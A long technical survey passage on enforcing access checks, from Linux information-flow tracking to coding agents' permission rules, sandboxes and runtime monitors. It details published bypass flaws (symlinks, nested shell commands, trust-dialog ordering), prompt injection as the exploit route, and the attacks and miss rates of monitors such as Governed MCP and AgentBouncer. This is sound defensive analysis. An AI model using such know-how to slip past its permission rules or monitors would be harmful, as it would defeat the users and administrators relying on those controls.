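Georget and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq to prove that this method never misses a flow in their model, and that every flow it reports could have happened given the events the tracker observed. No tracker with the same information could be more exact without risking a miss. The tracker will still label some data that never moved, so a policy based on the labels may block harmless requests.

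Rfblare, a version of KBlare for Linux 4.7, implements the method and adds hooks to mark where flows end. For mapped files, Rfblare gets the list of processes that currently have a file mapped from the kernel instead of keeping its own. Janus's developers had learned the risk of keeping a separate list when their own record of sockets went wrong. In a test that compiled the Linux kernel with up to 2,000 labelled source files, time spent inside the kernel rose by about 2% to 5%, and total time did not change significantly.

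The proof assumes that the tracker is notified whenever a flow opens or closes, so it can't establish that the real kernel has all the hooks needed. Rfblare's published list of monitored flows has no entry for splice, tee or vmsplice. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), a later CamFlow paper, overstates the static analysis when it says the analysis showed that a few extra hooks could properly intercept all flows between kernel objects. The static analysis examined each system call separately, and the work on concurrent calls shows why that isn't enough.

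### Complete for which purpose

Whether LSM's coverage is complete depends on what it is meant to cover. The hook for mapping a file is enough to decide whether a process may map it, but not to check every later read. A tracker can use the hook to record when data may start to move, but has to make assumptions about what moves after that. Network traffic has a similar gap. CamFlow could record incoming packets through an LSM hook, but LSM had no equivalent for outgoing ones, so CamFlow used the kernel's packet-filtering system for those.

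None of these properties covers covert channels. A program can leak information through one without copying any data, for example by varying how long it takes to do something. Laminar's designers paid special attention to such channels, while KBlare's ignored them.

The purpose also determines which flows a record may leave out. CamFlow lets users save space by recording only part of a system's activity, but Pasquier and colleagues warn that the record is then no longer guaranteed to be complete. A user verifying where a scientific result came from needs every flow into it, while a user finding out who received a patient's data needs every flow out of the patient's file. CamFlow can automatically follow data from a chosen file to everything it reaches, which suits the second task but could leave out some of the scientific result's sources.

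## Published flaws in the permission rules of coding agents

Like LSM's hooks, the permission rules in coding agents serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. They spare the user from approving every harmless step, and they keep the agent away from things it shouldn't touch. A rule can spare the user many approvals and still be bad at restricting the agent.

A coding agent often works on a programmer's own computer, where it edits files, runs tests and installs software. It usually has separate tools for files and for the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A file tool takes a path and reads, searches or changes that file. The shell tool takes a command, which can start other programs and so reach the same files by another route. The tool wrapper, part of the agent program, determines whether each call runs immediately, needs the user's approval or fails.

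### Rules on tool names, command text and paths

Anthropic documents three kinds of permission rule for its coding agent, Claude Code. An allow rule lets a tool call run without asking the user, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Because the program, not the model, enforces these rules, instructions in a prompt can change what the model tries to do but not what the program permits.

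A rule can cover a whole tool or only some uses of it. Claude Code compares the rule's pattern with the command's text for the shell tool and with the path for the file tools. If a rule denies a whole tool, Claude Code stops offering it to the model.

Matching command text takes the most work because one line can contain several commands. Claude Code splits the line and runs it without asking only if every part is acceptable. A deny rule blocks the line if it matches any part, even one nested inside another. Claude Code also has a built-in list of read-only commands. If it can't fully parse a line, or the line is longer than 10,000 characters, it doesn't treat the line as read-only and asks the user.

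OpenAI's agent, Codex, interprets less. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it splits a script into separate commands only if the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators. If the script uses variables, loops or redirection, Codex treats it as a single command. This is cautious for allow rules, because a rule allowing one harmless command won't approve a complicated script that contains it. But a rule that forbids a command won't match it inside such a script either. These rules decide which commands may run outside Codex's sandbox, so a script that no rule matches can still be subject to the sandbox's limits.

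Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, relies more on a model's judgement. In the mode that Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends, tool calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, and other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible. A small language model reviews the remaining shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools. Users can instruct this reviewer in plain English, for example to require approval for every command that uses Amazon's cloud service.

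The reviewer can open a script before the agent runs it, which a text pattern can't do. The reviewer can also make mistakes, and Cursor warns that it may allow a call the user would have blocked. If the script changed after the reviewer read it, there would also be a check-to-use gap.

### Whether a rule on a file binds a script

Suppose a programmer sets a rule that Claude Code must never read a file of passwords. The rule covers the built-in file tools and shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading a named file. By itself, it doesn't cover a script that opens the file when the agent runs it through the shell, or a command that searches a whole directory without naming the file.

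Anthropic recommends turning on Claude Code's operating-system sandbox to close this route. Claude Code adds the paths in its permission rules to the sandbox's configuration, so the kernel then applies them to shell commands and every program they start. But the sandbox has the opposite gap. As Anthropic explains, it doesn't limit the built-in file tools, and external tool servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. The two controls therefore cover different routes to the password file:

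| Route to the file | Rule against reading it | Sandbox set to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file-reading tool | Covered | Not covered |
| Recognised shell command that names the file | Covered | Covered |
| Script that opens the file itself | Not covered | Covered |
| External tool server on the same machine | Not covered | Not covered |

A separate rule can stop the agent from calling an external server's tools, but it can't control which files the server opens. Anthropic advises running the whole agent program in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

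These divisions are easy to miss. In August 2026 guidance on the two controls, the University of Vermont calls a deny rule set by an administrator "absolute" and recommends it for paths the agent should never touch. Users can't override such a rule, but a script may still get around it. The university does warn that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other.

A rule can also have no effect because it names the wrong tool. Claude Code accepts a rule that bars its search tool from a particular folder but ignores it, because searches follow the rules for reading. An administrator who doesn't know this could believe the rule protects the folder. Extensions called mods can also approve a call that a deny rule blocks, unless the computer has centrally managed settings or the user has signed in through an organization's account. By Anderson's reasoning, a mod with that power is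 part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny as the rest of it.

In Codex, a rule on a file also applies to scripts. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, still in beta in mid-2026, under which the operating system enforces path rules on commands that Codex runs in its sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox* confirms that programs such as package managers and test runners inherit the same limits. External tool servers, app connectors and commands that the user has allowed to run outside the sandbox have separate controls.

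OpenAI also warns that an agent allowed to edit a build script can change it inside the sandbox, and that another person or tool may later run the script outside. A permitted edit can therefore have effects that the rules do not allow.

In October 2026, Cursor added a setting that applies the same read limit to the file tools, searches and sandboxed commands. It is off by default, so the agent can normally read files outside the project without asking. Even when it is on, the file tool and the sandbox can apply the same entry differently. If a user allows only files of a certain type in a notes folder, the file tool can read only those files, but sandboxed commands can read the whole folder because the sandbox can't match such patterns.

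### Six fixed flaws and their causes

A documented limit differs from a flaw, in which the program fails to enforce a rule as its developers intended. Vendors publish security advisories about flaws, usually after fixing them. The six below come from four agents, including Google's Gemini CLI:

| Identifier | Agent | Published | Fixed in | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-39861 | Claude Code | 21 April 2026 | 2.1.64 | A second tool reached the same resource |
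| CVE-2025-54131 | Cursor | 1 August 2025 | 1.3 | The checker and the shell read the text differently |
| CVE-2025-59829 | Claude Code | 3 October 2025 | 1.0.120 | The path led to another file |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Claude Code | 19 March 2026 | 2.1.53 | The program acted before asking the user |
| GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g | Gemini CLI | 24 April 2026 | 0.39.1 | The program acted without asking the user |
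| CVE-2025-59532 | Codex CLI | 19 September 2025 | 0.39.0 | The model's output set the boundary |

The kernel cases would lead us to look for the first four causes, and each has at least one example. The Codex flaw doesn't fit any of them.

The first flaw let two tools do together what neither could do alone. Claude Code's sandbox stopped shell commands from writing outside the project but let them create symbolic links that pointed there. The part of the program that wrote files for the agent ran outside the sandbox. According to the advisory text reproduced in stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*, this part could follow such a link and write outside the project without asking the user. Garfinkel had described the same problem in system call wrappers.

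Anthropic's current editing tools reject writes to a path that is itself a link. If a directory earlier in the path is a link that leads outside the project, the write doesn't get the automatic approval available to other edits. Exploiting the flaw reliably would have required prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads so that the model follows them.

A shell can run one command to produce part of the text of another, and Cursor's allowlist for shell commands failed to stop commands nested in this way. The flaw affected only users who had switched from the default setting, which required approval of every command, to an allowlist (MITRE, 2025). The attacker again needed prompt injection to exploit the flaw. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3.

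A command allowlist has to interpret text the way the shell does, just as Janus had to find files the way the kernel does. This is hard because shell grammars are complicated and differ from one another. In a later Claude Code flaw, the checker misread syntax specific to one shell. Asking the user about anything the checker can't parse is a good defence, but it doesn't help when the checker parses a line incorrectly without detecting a problem.

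The third flaw concerned deny rules on files. If a user denied Claude Code access to a file, the agent could still read it through a symbolic link that it was able to access. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) gives the flaw a severity of only 2.3 out of 10. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.120 and published the advisory in October 2025. In February 2026 it published another advisory with nearly the same description, CVE-2026-25724, for a flaw it fixed in version 2.1.7. The advisories don't explain whether the first repair was incomplete or a later change undid it, as happened to the hooks on readv and writev.

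Claude Code now checks its rules against both the requested path and the file that path leads to. A deny rule applies if either matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do. When a file tool opens the approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place. This should make it much harder to redirect the path between the check and the opening of the file, although comparing locations is not quite the same as checking the file that the kernel has opened.

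The fourth flaw was in the order of start-up steps. When a user first opens a project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder, because a project can contain settings that change how the agent behaves. One such setting switches off permission prompts. Claude Code read that setting before deciding whether to ask about trust, so a malicious project could prevent the question from appearing. OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) rates this flaw 7.7. The flaw shows why Saltzer and Schroeder insisted in 1975 that checking must also cover start-up.

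Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.53. Currently, a project's allow rules take effect only after the user has trusted the folder, but its deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

Developers can run Gemini CLI without a person present, for example to review code that strangers submit to a project. In this mode, it trusted the project's folder and loaded its configuration without asking. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Novee Security found an outsider could use this to run commands on the host before the agent's sandbox had started. OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity of 10.

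Google's repair requires someone to trust the folder explicitly in this mode too. Automated jobs that relied on the old behaviour can't load a project's settings until their owners update the jobs. The same advisory covered a second mistake. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208 · Github Actions · @Google/Gemini-Cli+1* reproduces Google's explanation that an automatic-approval mode ignored detailed restrictions in the tool allowlist. If a user had allowed only one shell command, the agent could run any shell command.

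Unattended runs remain awkward for Claude Code too. It never shows the trust question during them, and it ignores the allow rules of any project that nobody has trusted. Other parts of the project can still take effect, so Anthropic tells users to decide beforehand which settings, automatic commands and tool servers may load.

The Codex flaw was in the sandbox itself. Codex could treat a working directory chosen by the model as the sandbox's writable folder, even if that directory was outside the user's project. The flaw didn't affect the separate restriction on network access. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59532* explains that version 0.39.0 instead bases the boundary on where the user started the session and validates it. Because the model had supplied one of the limits, the operating system could have enforced all of them and still let the agent write in the wrong place. This comes closest to a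 failure of Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper proof.

Another Cursor flaw from 2025 points to a cause that the four categories also leave out. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-54136*, someone could run code on the user's computer by changing an external-tool configuration that the user had already trusted. The user's approval still applied after the configuration changed. Memory-mapped files in Linux had a similar problem.

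### Convenience and security boundaries

Vendors generally reply that approval rules are not meant to be a firm boundary. In 2025 Cursor wrote that it did not consider its allowlist "to be a security control". In late 2026 its *Agent Security* described all the run modes, including the model that reviews calls, as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Anthropic makes a narrower statement, that a shell rule against a program covers the way the model usually starts it but may miss the same program started another way. It recommends the sandbox for users who need enforcement.

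*Sandboxing*, from the maker of Zed, another code editor, similarly calls tool permissions "of limited use" for complicated scripts. A lecture at UT Austin distinguishes what an agent can touch from when it must ask. OpenAI designed Codex around the same division, with a sandbox to limit what the agent can touch and an approval policy to determine when it must ask.

This reply is convincing for rules that match command text, because no practical pattern can recognise every way of starting a program. It is less convincing for a rule that denies access to a file, because most users would expect "never read this file" to apply however the agent tries to read it. The vendors also treat the rules as more than a convenience, since they publish advisories and fix the code when someone bypasses a rule. Cursor did so for its allowlist in the same year that it declined to call the allowlist a security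 control.

Isolation has limits too. Two of the six flaws let an agent write outside the area its sandbox was supposed to protect. A sandbox also can't determine whether the user wants an agent to delete a record through an online service it has permission to use. That requires an approval rule based on reliable information about what the call will do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always asks for approval before a destructive call to an external tool if the tool's description marks the call as destructive. If the description leaves that out, Codex may not ask.

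### Why the advisories can't give a rate

The published flaws are evidence that these mistakes happen in widely used agents, but not of how often. The site stack.watch lists 12 flaws in Claude Code for 2025 and 17 for 2026 up to mid-May. Anthropic attributes six of the 29 to errors in parsing shell commands. In another seven, something in a project could take effect before the user had answered the trust question, or without the question appearing. The increase from 2025 to 2026 could come from new features or from more people looking for flaws, and the total includes unrelated problems, such as a failure to verify the identity of a remote computer.

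Comparisons between vendors are even less reliable. Backslash Security found that Cursor's security fixes are spread across three sources and that some of its advisories have no CVE number. The Gemini CLI advisory, which covers the most severe flaw in the table, has no CVE number either, so a count of CVEs would leave that flaw out.

Vendors also differ from case to case in what they count as a flaw. GitLab lists an advisory for Claude Code about the wording of its trust question, which didn't make clear that answering "yes" would let the agent execute files in the folder. Anthropic changed the wording, and the code didn't need repair. By contrast, Claude Code's documented limits include scripts that open a file despite a deny rule, so this doesn't count as a flaw.

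## Counting the paths from an agent to the system: Governed MCP

Security advisories cover only reported routes around a check. In *Governed MCP*, a preprint revised in July 2026, the independent researcher Daeyeon Son instead lists the routes by which an agent can reach the system and tests whether each one goes through a check. This was practical because Son also wrote the operating system, Anima OS. It is experimental, has about 286,000 lines of Rust, and includes a gateway in its kernel that checks agents' tool calls.

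### Why the check is in the kernel

Many tool wrappers are libraries that the agent program loads into its own process. Son objects that a library can't restrain the process that contains it. The library shares its memory and permissions with the rest of the program, so other code in the process can skip the library, alter it, or change its result before the program acts on it. Stricter checks in the library don't help, because nothing isolates the library from the code it is supposed to restrain. Jain and Sekar made a similar point in 2000 about wrappers that replaced library functions.

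This argument applies to code that runs in the process, not to the text a model produces. If a model can only request tool calls, and the agent program passes every request to the library, the library can still block them. The protection fails if the process also runs a malicious plug-in or code that the model wrote, or if a developer forgets to call the library on one route.

Agents on Anima OS run as WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for programs. The kernel compiles this code so that it can use only its own memory and call only the functions the kernel provides, known as host functions. The agent has no other way to open a file or send data, and it can't alter the gateway. These limits depend on the compiler, Cranelift, working correctly. Son treats this as a precondition and acknowledges that past bugs in Cranelift weakened this kind of isolation.

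### One call through the gateway

Suppose an agent asks a shell tool to overwrite the computer's boot disk with zeros. The call goes through six layers, and a refusal by any of them ends it:

1. The gateway checks that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right format.
2. It compares the agent's trust level with the level the tool requires. An agent of unknown origin can't use the shell tool at all.
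3. It checks that the agent isn't calling the tool too often.
4. It searches the arguments for known signs of prompt injection, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions.
5. It asks a language model whether the action is dangerous.
6. It applies twelve fixed rules, one of which forbids destructive disk operations.

If the agent has enough trust, this call passes the first four layers, because it is well formed and contains no suspicious phrase. For the fifth layer, the gateway doesn't wait for the model to write an answer. It compares the scores that the model gives to "Dangerous" and "Safe" as the next word, and corrects the difference for the model's general bias towards one of them. It then converts the result, *s*, into a confidence *p* between 0 and 1:

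> p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The gateway refuses the call if *p* is above 0.90, meaning *s* is above about 2.2. If *p* is between 0.70 and 0.90, it logs a warning but lets the call continue. The disk command scored 6.2, a confidence of about 0.998, so the gateway would refuse it.

If the model is unavailable, the gateway refuses every call, which is safe but makes every tool depend on the model. The other layers and the log together take about 11 microseconds, while the model took 358 milliseconds per call when Son ran it on an ordinary operating system. The model averaged 2.6 seconds on Anima OS in a test with full-length prompts. It also handles only one check at a time, so several busy agents would soon have to queue.

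Each log entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain, but a new chain starts whenever the computer restarts. The log also stores only a fingerprint of the arguments, so an investigator can confirm a guess about what the agent asked for but can't recover the request. Son writes that every decision gets an entry, but the published algorithm adds none when it refuses a call because the model is unavailable.

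The gateway falls far short of Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely. The kernel alone has about 194,000 lines of code, and a flaw in it could compromise the gateway. The gateway's decisions also depend on a model with about seven billion parameters, and no analysis can yet establish how such a model will judge every possible call. Anima OS doesn't verify the model file at startup, so anyone able to replace the file could change those decisions.

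### Fifty-nine paths

Son counted three kinds of path: host functions, registered tools, and the system calls available to ordinary programs on Anima OS. The results were:

| Kind of path | Total | Checked | No check needed | Reaches a resource unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host functions | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

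Of the ten paths that need no check, five only read descriptive information, such as the list of available tools, and five access no protected resource. The six unchecked system calls store and fetch data, read and write a key-value store, and send and receive messages. Son plans to route these calls through the gateway in a later version.

The gateway therefore checks 43 of the 59 paths, or 73%. If we leave out the ten that Son classifies as harmless, which need no check, it checks 43 of 49, or 88%. The second figure is the better measure of mediation, as long as Son's classification is right.

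Both figures combine kinds of path with very different coverage. The gateway checks every host function and tool that needs checking, but only 8 of the 14 system calls that reach a resource, or 57%. An agent in the WebAssembly sandbox can't make system calls directly, so the gaps matter for code that runs as an ordinary program. Counting the 20 tools separately also raises the overall score, even though a sandboxed agent reaches all of them through the same host function. Without those 20 entries, the gateway checks 23 of 29 paths, or 79%.

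In an earlier version of the paper, Son claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". Son withdrew that claim and now claims complete mediation only for the host functions and tools. The new count comes from a test inside Anima OS that requested a verdict from the gateway for each tool without carrying out the call. This is good evidence that the gateway can return a verdict on all 20 tools, but weaker evidence that no other route leads to them. To rule out other routes, Son relies on the structure of the code, in which the function that runs a tool is not available to the sandbox.

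Unlike PeX's search of the Linux kernel, the test starts from a list of known entry points, so it would not reveal any that Son had overlooked. It also counts the shell tool as one path, although a single command can affect many files.

Son lists other things that the argument for mediation doesn't cover, including flaws in the kernel or hardware, information leaks through timing, and some unusual ways for WebAssembly code to return control to the kernel. Agents can also pass data through shared memory, which the gateway doesn't inspect. There is also a gap between check and use, because the gateway checks a file path as text and the tool looks up the file later. Son considers this gap closed when an agent runs as a single thread but open when several things run at once. Although the gateway is in the kernel, it has the same weakness as the system call wrappers because it checks names.

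### Checked calls that the gateway misjudged

Son also tested the gateway's decisions on 101 tool calls, of which 37 were dangerous and 64 harmless:

| Version of the gateway | Dangerous calls refused, of 37 |
|---|---|
| All six layers | 30 |
| Without the search for suspicious phrases | 31 |
| Without the language model | 10 |

The full gateway missed seven dangerous calls and refused nine harmless ones. One missed call was a shell command that hid every file in a website's folder by renaming it, which would have taken the site down. The command looked like an ordinary renaming loop, and the model gave it a score of −1.3. All seven missed calls had gone through the gateway, so closing the six unchecked system calls would not have stopped any of them.

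Most of the gateway's ability to catch dangerous calls depends on the model, since the fixed rules alone caught barely a quarter of them. The gateway's performance in real use is harder to predict, because Son wrote and labelled the 101 calls and the rate of false alarms varied greatly between tests. The gateway refused 14% of the harmless calls in this test but none of the 84 harmless actions in another test of 260. On XSTest, a public set of prompts that includes harmless questions written to sound unsafe, the default model alone flagged 86% of the harmless ones. Those questions aren't tool calls, but the result suggests that unusual wording could cause many false alarms.

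### Agenra and Metis

*Agenra* uses fixed rules instead of a model to make the decision. Suppose an agent has to send Alice the public part of a private report exactly once. The application writes a policy that names the tool for removing private fields, the directory that holds Alice's address, and the number of sends allowed. When the agent tries to send a message, the monitor checks that the text came from the right tool, that the address matches the one from the directory, and that both the user and the application still permit a send.

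Because of these limits, relaxing a policy can easily block actions it used to allow. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and the next allows a single deletion of file A. The agent can delete A and then B. An administrator now widens the first permission to cover either file. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened one. The remaining permission covers only A, so the monitor blocks the deletion of B, but it would let the agent delete A again if a new copy appeared.

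The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove when a change to the policy preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. In a test of 51 changes that the team wrote, the method certified all 21 that preserved the required sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sends from one to two preserves every old sequence but also lets the agent send the report twice.

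Lean also checked proofs about the functions the running monitor uses to make decisions, including proofs that each permission stays within its limit and that an argument came from the required tool. These proofs are much stronger evidence about the decisions than Son's 101 test calls. But they assume that calls happen one at a time, that Python code passes each call to the monitor correctly and runs exactly what the monitor approved, and that tools do only what their declarations state. In one experiment, a tool deleted more than it had declared, and the monitor did not stop it.

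The proofs also don't establish that every call reaches the monitor. The team lists this property, complete mediation, among the remaining assumptions and acknowledges that its boundary inside the Python process doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. Son's objection to libraries therefore applies to Agenra if untrusted code runs in the same process.

*Metis* (Yu, 2026) focuses on the different ways an agent can produce the same effect. An agent can change a file with a built-in tool, a shell command, an alias for another tool, an MCP tool, or an MCP tool that a plug-in loads. Metis looks up all of these in one registry and sends them through one permission gate, so developers don't have to write a separate check for each.

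Yu tested one permitted and one forbidden change on each of the five routes, and the gate made the right decision in all ten cases. Yu checked only the gate's decisions and didn't carry out the changes. The results show that the gate treats these examples consistently, but ten hand-written cases can't establish that every tool goes through it or that an allowed call does only what the gate approved. Metis also relies on each tool's own description of the permissions it needs. In a mode that skips most approval questions, an error in the model that classifies commands lets the command run.

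The three designs are strong in different places:

| Design | Evidence about its decisions | Whether calls reach the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Governed MCP | Refused 30 of 37 dangerous calls in one test | Kernel boundary and a path count, with six unchecked system calls |
| Agenra | Machine-checked proofs about its rules | Assumed |
| Metis | Ten correct test decisions | One registry for five routes, with no proof that it covers everything |

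When an agent requests several calls at once, Metis also settles all the questions for the user before it starts any of the permitted calls. *Stop Means Stop* reports tests of six other agent frameworks, five of which could ask for approval before an action. In all five, an approval request paused only its own branch of the work. Another action in the same step, such as sending an email, could run before the user answered, and rejecting the request then came too late to stop it.

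In tests with real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks that could produce the problem. On a more natural set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw is probably rare in everyday use. However, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model request the calls together.

### Searching agent software for missing checks

Son could list Anima OS's entry points by hand, but thousands of developers write MCP servers, and each decides where to put the checks. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents MCPAuthChecker, the closest tool to PeX for these servers. It uses the code analysis tool CodeQL to look for servers that act on a tool call without checking who made it.

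MCPAuthChecker first finds the functions that handle tool calls, which is difficult because servers register their tools in many ways. It then follows the function calls from each handler to sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and looks for an authorization check on each path. Some servers check the user once and remember the result, so a later call from someone else may be allowed under the first user's approval. When MCPAuthChecker can't determine from the code whether this can happen, it runs the server and tests whether a call succeeds.

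The researchers collected 6,137 servers and classified 2,846 of them (46.4%) as insecure. The percentages in their breakdown by popularity imply that only 5,400 servers were classified, which would raise the share to 53%. They found tools with no authorization check in 1,279 servers. On a sample of 100 projects, their detection tool's recall for authorization, the share of real cases it detected, was 92.3% for Python and 90.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates of 4.2% and 4.8%.

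Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and communicate only with the program that started them, so a missing check on the caller matters less there. These figures therefore don't mean that an attacker could take over half of all MCP servers. Huang and colleagues separately examined 87 popular projects and found eight (about 9%) with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server. That share is still high for widely used software.

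Other surveys cover more code but also leave it unclear how servers are deployed. *Exposed by Design* (2026) compares three static studies, which covered 1,899 repositories, 39,884 repositories and 67,057 registry entries. None tested running servers, so they could not show which access controls were in force. An administrator might have put a login in front of a server whose code has none, or switched off a check that the code contains.

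ClawAudit examines the agent program instead of the tool server. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, wrote 47 rules for the code scanner Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL, based on past flaws in the agent OpenClaw. Many of these look for a risky operation in a function that doesn't also contain the expected check. The team wrote them from 229 security advisories and tested them on 217 later ones:

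| Tool | Later flaws found with standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

CodeQL's standard rules found none of the 18 missing-authorization flaws, while the new rules found 15. Some of the 18 came from the set that the team used to write the new rules. The test was also lenient, because a warning anywhere in a file that the repair changed counted as finding the flaw.

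On OpenClaw's full code, the two versions of ClawAudit produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. The researchers read 25 from each and judged six of the 50 (12%) correct. A common cause of false warnings was a check in a separate helper function that the rule couldn't detect. ClawAudit's rules come from known flaws. As future work, its developers suggest inferring the required checks from existing code, as PeX does.

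*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a manual reading of the code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may use, but none by default checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. A refund tool may therefore accept any amount in the right format unless the developer adds a limit or the payment service refuses it. In the terms used for Linux, these frameworks check the tool's name but lack the complete authorization that a payment needs.

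Checks on values also need care. The spending limit in an early version of Mellafe Zuvic's own gate accepted "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results, because that value never counts as greater than a limit. The repaired version accepts only ordinary numbers within the permitted range.

None of this establishes that the action a user approves is the one that runs. An agent program may save a request while it waits for approval, then rebuild it from stored data. In *From Approval to Execution*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool called APAS-Finder to find cases where a repair checks the original request but the program runs a rebuilt version. Its predictions matched all 28 outcomes in a controlled test. CQUAL found the same kind of gap between check and use in Linux's file locking.

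## Checking agents at the operating-system boundary: AgentBouncer and Kairos

APAS-Finder can help establish that the tool call a user approved is the one that runs, but not what the tool does once it starts. *AgentBouncer*, by Joos and Pradel of the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, describes a tool meant to check that a patch (a set of proposed code changes) is well formed. It does so, but also silently deletes the file where Linux keeps the passwords of user groups. A wrapper that checks tool calls would not detect the deletion, because the request and the result it receives are both ordinary.

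Monitoring the operating system for harmful events is not enough either if the monitor reacts only after they happen. Joos and Pradel tested the patch tool with AgentSentinel, an existing monitor that works this way. AgentSentinel correctly identified the deletion and killed the process, but the file had already been deleted. AgentBouncer instead checks system calls before the kernel carries them out.

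### How AgentBouncer decides on a system call

AgentBouncer runs as a process outside the container where the tools run. A seccomp filter makes the kernel suspend the tools' system calls for using files, running programs, connecting to the network and managing processes, and refer them to AgentBouncer. For each call, AgentBouncer notes the operation, the resource and, for files, whether the tool wants to read or write. It then goes through up to four steps:

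1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request during the agent's current task.
2. It looks for a matching rule in a preset profile.
3. It checks whether an earlier decision allowed a whole folder or group of web addresses that contains the resource.
4. If none of these settles the matter, it asks a language model, called the arbiter.

The default profile's 60 rules all allow something, such as running the system's standard programs or reading shared libraries. Users can add rules that refuse requests, which take priority over the others. Joos and Pradel left such rules out of the default profile so that it wouldn't be tailored to their test attacks.

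The arbiter receives the request along with the user's task, the tool call, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason for the call. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It refuses an unsafe request however necessary it is, and allows a clearly safe one even if the need for it is unclear. For requests between these extremes, the less necessary a request seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. For example, adding a line to the shell's start-up file makes sense if the user wants to change where the shell looks for programs, but not if the user only wants an updated README file.

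A system call for a network connection gives only the numerical address and port, so installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can look the same. AgentBouncer therefore blocks direct connections to other machines and makes tools go through its own proxy, which decrypts web traffic so that the arbiter can judge the full web address and contents of each request.

If AgentBouncer refuses a call, the tool gets a permission error but can keep running. In the patch example, the deletion failed, the tool finished its advertised check, and the agent completed its task. AgentBouncer also reports the arbiter's refusals to the agent so it can avoid repeating the action.

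The first three steps make this practical. An average task without an attack involved 28,167 decisions, of which the profile settled 96.7% and the arbiter fewer than eight. Sending every request to the arbiter would have taken about 25 hours and cost $13 per task, instead of 25 seconds and less than half a cent.

### AgentBouncer's tests

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering an attack: an instruction inserted into the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and malicious code in the project that ran during testing. This gave 340 attacks. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, was meanwhile trying to fix real bugs in open-source software. The last two columns below come from runs without an attack:

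| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Harmless tool calls that failed because of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% | None |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard | Tool calls, with a model | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
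| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they run | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.3% |

Llama Guard stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by refusing so many tool calls that the agent could hardly work. Drift rarely interfered with harmless work, but it missed every attack hidden in a tool, a script or the project's own code.

AgentBouncer refused at least one system call in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, though most of these tools carried on without the refused call. For example, the command that lists files shows the owners' ID numbers if it can't look up their names. With AgentBouncer, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, and model costs rose by 38%. The delay is acceptable for an agent working in the background but annoying for a user waiting for the result.

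Most of the 36 successful attacks were only partial steps, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Others succeeded because the arbiter doesn't receive the text that a program writes to a file. This mattered for attacks that tried to plant malicious code in the shell's start-up file, where 5 of the 20 attempts succeeded. The attacks weren't adapted to AgentBouncer, so an attacker who studied it might do better.

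When the researchers removed the arbiter and refused everything outside the profile, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of its tasks. The arbiter therefore helps mainly by letting the agent work, though it also lets some attacks through.

### How Kairos holds effects

AgentBouncer has to allow or refuse each request immediately. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence needed to decide may not exist yet. Suppose an agent is setting up a project using a guide it found online, which tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. The script might be malicious, but honest guides often recommend such scripts, so refusing would block legitimate work.

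The Kairos system lets the agent continue as if it had installed the script, but keeps the script out of the real project. When the agent saves a version, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. Kairos blocks the transfer and now has enough evidence to discard the script as well.

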